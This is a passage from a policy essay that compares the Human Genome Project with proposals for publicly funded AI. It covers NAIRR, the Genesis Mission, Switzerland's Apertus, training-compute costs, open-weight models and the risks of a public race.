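- Many more AI specialists on the government's own staff.

Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, a former White House official, worried mainly about a government depending on a few companies for AI. It might have to accept their prices, and a company could withhold its service over a political disagreement. They argued that a public system would help even if only the government used it, because companies would have to compete with the government's option of doing the work itself. They also wanted rules like those for railways and other utilities. One would bar companies that provide computing power from also developing models, and another would require providers to serve all customers on equal terms.

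The existing American programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), falls short of this standard. It gives researchers access to computing power, data and models, but Sitaraman and Pascal considered its pilot "not truly public" because it relied on AI companies to contribute equipment. The programme has since grown, and Klosowski (2026) reports in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI* that the National Science Foundation announced an operations centre for it in September 2026. The centre will coordinate access to these resources, which is much less than running a public rival to ChatGPT.

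*Public AI: Infrastructure for the Common Good*, by the Public AI Network (2024), a group of researchers and policy specialists, sets out the possibilities in more detail. It distinguishes public versions of AI components from a complete public service that would compete directly with the big companies. It also proposes AI tools for needs the market neglects, such as free medical advice. Its historical models include the BBC, the American postal service and CERN, the European physics laboratory. The table shows some of its examples from 2024.

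| Part of the AI system | Private provider | Public counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Amazon and Microsoft cloud services | NAIRR; Empire AI in New York |
| Specialist training data | Scale AI | None yet |
| Models | ChatGPT, Llama, Claude | GPT-SW3 (Sweden), Falcon (United Arab Emirates), SEA-LION (Singapore) |
| Auditing | Private auditing tools | UK AI Safety Institute |
| Complete service | OpenAI, Anthropic | None yet |

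The last row shows the largest practical difference from the HGP, whose job was mostly done once it had posted a sequence. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argued that publishing a model is not enough to let everyone use it, because somebody has to adapt it, run it on expensive computers and supervise it. They wanted public institutions to pay for that work. Vincent and colleagues had earlier suggested several forms these institutions could take, from a national AI agency, like a national health service, to something like a library, where people could try different models and get help with them.

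Other proposals focus less on a single public rival. The Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI* (2024) called for a wide range of projects, arguing that the market underfunds useful work such as detecting illegal mining. Tech Brew (2024) reported that Mozilla also wanted antitrust action and public money for open infrastructure and research. Open Future's *White Paper on Public AI* recommended public computing power for fully open projects, which is closer to the HGP's policy of funding work on condition that the results are free.

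### The Genesis Mission

In the United States, advocates have also cited the HGP to argue for working with the AI companies. In late 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI for scientific research. In *An AI agent just broke containment. Congress needs a $3 billion response* (2026), published in the Washington Examiner, University of Arizona president Suresh Garimella asked Congress to give the mission $1.2 billion in the 2027 fiscal year and at least $3 billion a year after that. He wrote that Apollo, the HGP and the national laboratories had "turned scientific possibility into national strength". Garimella chairs a subcommittee that advises the department on the mission, and he wanted some of the money to go to universities.

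Garimella's plan is nearly the reverse of Goodson's proposal. Companies would supply the most advanced models and the hardware, the department would supply secure facilities, and universities would supply scientists. Working with private suppliers is consistent with the precedent, since the HGP did so too. But the HGP made sure that the sequence was free to everyone, and Garimella did not ask for anything similar.

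The government's announcements also suggest partnership. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) quoted the head of the federal standards agency, who hoped to produce results that could readily move to the private sector. The mission's founding order uses the Manhattan Project, not the HGP, as its precedent. The think tank IFP objected that the Manhattan Project had one goal and the Genesis Mission has 26. The HGP would be an awkward comparison for the same reason, since it had a single sequence to finish.

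Some people are also concerned that the Genesis Mission will take funding from other science. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, wrote that the mission's head, Darío Gil, had disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

Two former Biden administration officials, Prabhakar and Ramzanali (2025), have proposed a use of public money that resembles the HGP more closely, though they don't cite it. In *America Needs Better AI Ambitions*, they wanted the government to invest in data, computing power and testing where companies have little reason to do so. One of their examples is an AI model that could predict whether a new drug will be safe and effective. Drug companies hold the clinical data needed to train it, including data from failed trials, but seldom share it. The government would fund the research and create ways for the companies to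 pool their data.

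## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The HGP had about as much money for its draft as Celera had, and it started eight years earlier. Its target was fixed, no one else was offering the genome for free, and its product was safe to publish. Public AI would have few of these advantages.

### Money

The two sides of the genome race were more evenly funded than the HGP's total budget suggests. The $3.8 billion from Congress also paid for maps, new technology and the genomes of other species. The NIH's genome institute has estimated that the draft human genome alone cost about $300 million worldwide, close to what Perkin-Elmer announced for Celera.

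AI has nothing like this balance. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). The task force that planned NAIRR, the US programme that gives researchers computing power, put its full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, according to the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional. That is about $430 million a year. The four companies spent more than 900 times as much.

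But those companies use their data centres mostly for things other than training a single model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of them had set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

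A training run of 10^26 operations would cost roughly $170 million, less than Perkin-Elmer put into Celera in 1998. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, the run would take one chip 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 70 million hours. The estimate assumes that a chip rents for $2.50 an hour.

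A public lab would have to spend much more than $170 million to keep up. That figure doesn't cover salaries, data, or the experiments that come before a successful run, and it probably doesn't cover Anthropic's largest models. One commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) pointed out that a statement about "most" models leaves room for the biggest to have used more compute. Anthropic also believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), so a new lab might need more operations to get the same result.

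A single training run can be a small part of an AI company's computing work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. A lab with a third of those chips could do 10^26 operations in a little over two days. A government could easily afford one strong model, but it would struggle to pay for the research needed to develop the next one.

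### A target that moves

The human genome is fixed, so once the HGP had posted an accurate sequence for a stretch of it, nobody had to do that work again, and scientists still use the sequence. AI models, however, go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had risen almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two years before.

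Apertus, for example, is a public model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Its developers, the Swiss AI Initiative, publish its weights (the trained parameters), training data, code and methods. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this version took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixteenth of Kaplan's figure. At the same assumed prices, that computing would cost about $11 million.

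Apertus has done fairly well for such a small sum. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported more than four million downloads and some practical uses, but also weaknesses on key tasks that made it less competitive. Version 1.5, from July 2026, added reasoning and the ability to process more than text, both of which commercial models had offered for well over a year.

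A large model also costs more per use than a genome database. GenBank needs staff and computers, but one more download of a sequence costs almost nothing, whereas every answer from a large model uses expensive chips. Tan and colleagues compared open models to a free library so large that most visitors can't find a book without hiring a private guide. A nonprofit called the Public AI Inference Utility runs Apertus for the public on donated computing power. Running a service also helps developers improve a model, because they can see where it fails. The Apertus team had to find a partner to get such feedback, and in September 2026 it arranged to receive voluntary feedback from users of Lumo, an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

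Public models can last longer if they do a narrower job. LAION, a nonprofit that trained models on public supercomputers in Germany and Italy, makes a model that links language to sound. Tan and colleagues counted 14 million monthly downloads of it in January 2026. The investor David Siegel wrote in *I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (2026) that much useful work doesn't need the most advanced model. Both points support building public models, but neither shows that a public project can match the leading companies.

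### Starting from behind

A public AI project would start behind private companies, whereas the HGP had been running for eight years when Celera appeared. Celera also started late but caught up within about two years, so a late start doesn't make catching up impossible. But Celera could download the HGP's data every day, and the leading AI companies publish much less. Ball wrote in early 2024 that these companies had already tried most of the ideas that academics were testing, often on a larger scale. Stanford then had several hundred H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

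The main American programmes give researchers access to equipment and let them decide what to build, rather than trying to catch up. The University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin will jointly run NAIRR's new operations centre, according to Jamison (2026) in *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) has also started a $100 million programme that will first support 10 regional computing hubs, as Bennet (2026) reported in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*.

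The Genesis Mission has more money. The White House announced more than $5 billion for it in July 2026. In October the Department of Energy awarded another $159 million to research projects, bringing the first year's total to 297 by the department's count (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). The mission's head, Darío Gil, has spent months asking Congress for more (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). But Gil is aiming for what he calls an "Internet of Science", according to Zhang, rather than a public rival to ChatGPT.

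Europe comes closer to trying. OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 institutions, is developing fully open models and has more than 10 million chip-hours on four public supercomputers. That is about a seventh of what a training run of 10^26 operations would need on H100s, and some of the group's chips are older and slower than H100s. Tan and colleagues, who support the project and in some cases work on it, called the quality of its models so far "unremarkable" compared with the best open ones.

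Glenn Lockwood, who moved from government supercomputing to the AI industry, thinks the public side can't catch up. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, he responded to Sitaraman and Pascal's 2024 proposal for a public option. His main objection was staffing. He wrote that the government would have to pay AI experts more than it pays the president, and that even then many would dislike working in a slow bureaucracy that tolerates poor performance. He also asked what would happen to a public data centre when Congress failed to pass a budget. He called building government models to compete with the largest companies "not tractable, full stop", and preferred partnerships like those that already supply the national laboratories with supercomputers.

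Tan and colleagues answered the general charge that public AI would be inefficient and unable to attract talent, though they did not name Lockwood. They pointed to GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope as public successes. They also argued that public AI need not be built by government employees, since public money could support nonprofits or a joint venture of several countries, like the aircraft maker Airbus.

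The HGP supports this reply on staffing, because universities and independent institutes that set their own pay did much of its sequencing. The project also counts against Lockwood's claim that the US government has been a great innovator only where business had no interest. But the HGP's scientists did not have to turn down the kind of pay AI companies offer, and none of the successes that Tan and colleagues listed required outpacing an industry that was already ahead.

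The economist Jeremy Nighohossian raised different problems in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026), after the journalist Ezra Klein proposed a public option. He predicted that a government model would be "obsolete before it was finished", citing the failed launch of Healthcare.gov, the government's health insurance website. He expected politicians to fight over where to put the data centres and add costly conditions about unions and American equipment. They might interfere with the model too, for example by deciding how much it should trust the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*.

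Tan and colleagues responded to the view that the market is already working by writing that "access is not governance". A company can offer a good model cheaply today and withdraw it tomorrow, and the public can't inspect how it works. They wanted to ensure a lasting alternative to private labs, not to replace them. This explains why anyone would want a public model, but it doesn't address Nighohossian's doubts about cost and speed.

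They cited CERN and the body that sets web standards as institutions designed to resist political capture. Those examples are weak because neither institution has to answer the public's questions about abortion or immigration, as a public AI would. The HGP didn't have to either, and whether its laboratories had read DNA correctly didn't depend on who won an election.

### Free models from private companies

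Free models already exist, and private companies make most of the best ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. The strongest are now Chinese and are some months behind the best closed models. In December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in the Hamiltonian Journal, says Chinese developers in general have cut their lag behind American ones from years to months.

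People use these models heavily. In *Mozilla President*, Mozilla's president, Mark Surman (2026), cited a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Open models' share of the text it processed rose from 1 or 2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent by mid-2025. Developers who use such a service are looking for alternatives, so the share among all users is probably lower.

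Open-weight models put pressure on AI companies much as the HGP put pressure on Celera. Celera's customers paid for a head start of about two years over the free data. AI companies' customers now pay partly for a head start of some months over the free models, and partly for convenience and support. But the HGP eventually sequenced everything Celera had to sell, whereas AI companies keep developing newer models, so they always have something to charge for that open-weight developers haven't yet matched.

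A bigger difference is that the HGP had promised to keep releasing data, while today's companies can stop at any time, which is why Siegel called their openness "a favor". Tan and colleagues cited reports that Llama 4 would be the last of Meta's open Llama models, and noted that the Chinese company Alibaba ended free access to its Qwen Code tool in April 2026. A company can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but a model becomes outdated much faster than a genome, so losing the next release matters more. Most companies also keep their training data and code secret, while Apertus's are public.

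Governments can cut off access too. Surman wrote that other countries were alarmed in 2026 when the US government acted to suspend access to Mythos, an Anthropic model. This is a good reason for a country such as Switzerland to want a model it can run itself, though a downloaded Chinese model would meet part of that need.

A public model adds less as companies give away more good models. The HGP was the only free source of most human genes, whereas Apertus competes with free models that are better and more popular. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had about 6 million downloads a month in early 2026, more than Apertus had in its whole first year. For now, a public model is useful mainly as a system that researchers can fully inspect and as insurance in case private companies stop releasing weights. If they did stop, its value would rise sharply.

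### Risk

The HGP's scientists worried about releasing errors, but nobody could use the reference sequence directly as a weapon. A powerful model can help someone write malicious software, and once its weights are public, users can train away its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. Tan and colleagues accepted that open models are often less safe than closed ones.

Siegel answers that science has always published results that might be misused, and that closed models also leak. He thinks an open model should be judged by how much risk it adds to what is already available. That is a good defence of Apertus, since anyone who wanted to do harm could download a stronger model. It doesn't work for Goodson's proposal, a public project that overtakes the companies and then gives its model away. Such a project could keep its weights private and offer only a service, but it would then give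 up the free release that made the HGP worth copying.

Cheaper training also worsens this problem. The low figure Kaplan disclosed suggests a government could afford a strong model, but so could many other groups. backslashN called the figure bad news for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large stocks of chips.

A public competitor might also make everyone hurry. Celera's arrival led the HGP to rush out a draft, although Waterston feared for the quality of the finished sequence. The HGP could correct its mistakes later, which may not be possible with a dangerous AI system. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 that labs adopt common limits on their models and not exceed each limit until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan offered to work on shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Another leading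 developer would make such an agreement harder to reach, particularly if its government had funded it to beat a foreign rival. The *Hamiltonian Journal* essay called for a national consortium to stay ahead of China.

However, a public lab would have no investors pressing it to release a model early, and governments could require it to let outside auditors in. Tan and colleagues described a proposed four-level scale for such audits, from limited tests by outsiders to checks strong enough to support a treaty. They placed most current arrangements at the lowest level. The argument about racing is still hypothetical, because no public project in Europe or the United States is close enough to the leading companies to hurry them.

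### What would be closer to the genome

Some other things that governments could provide resemble the genome more than a leading model does.

| Resource | Stays useful once published? | Can many people use it at once for little money? |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome sequence | Yes | Yes |
| Leading AI model | For months | No, each use needs computing power |
| Scientific training data | Often for decades | Yes |
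| Computing power | Cannot be published, and chips age | No |
| Evaluations | Until developers train on them | Yes, but running them costs money |

Scientific data is the best match. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from a public database of protein structures that laboratories had been filling since the 1970s. The NSF announced $83 million in 2026 for shared data systems, about half the price of the training run calculated above. But data has problems that the genome sequence mostly avoided. Tan and colleagues pointed out that unclear copyright makes training data risky to share, and medical records raise privacy questions. Free data would also help the large AI companies, just as the HGP's data helped Celera.

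Computing power is less like the genome, since a chip that one researcher is using is not available to another. But a government can attach conditions to the computing power it provides. Siegel wanted public computing grants for open research and a rule that AI built with public money is open by default. The HGP's main funders enforced the Bermuda Principles in a similar way. Ball wanted the federal government to provide shared computing for AI research and argued that it should eventually own the machines because renting them costs more in the long run.

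Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, are harder to treat as a public resource. If developers train a model on published questions, its score means little, so testers have to keep some questions secret and write new ones. Public bodies can still fill gaps that companies leave. SEA-HELM, a Singapore-backed set of tests, checks how well models handle Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Such testing needs steady funding, as the genome databases do, but costs far less than trying to build the best model.
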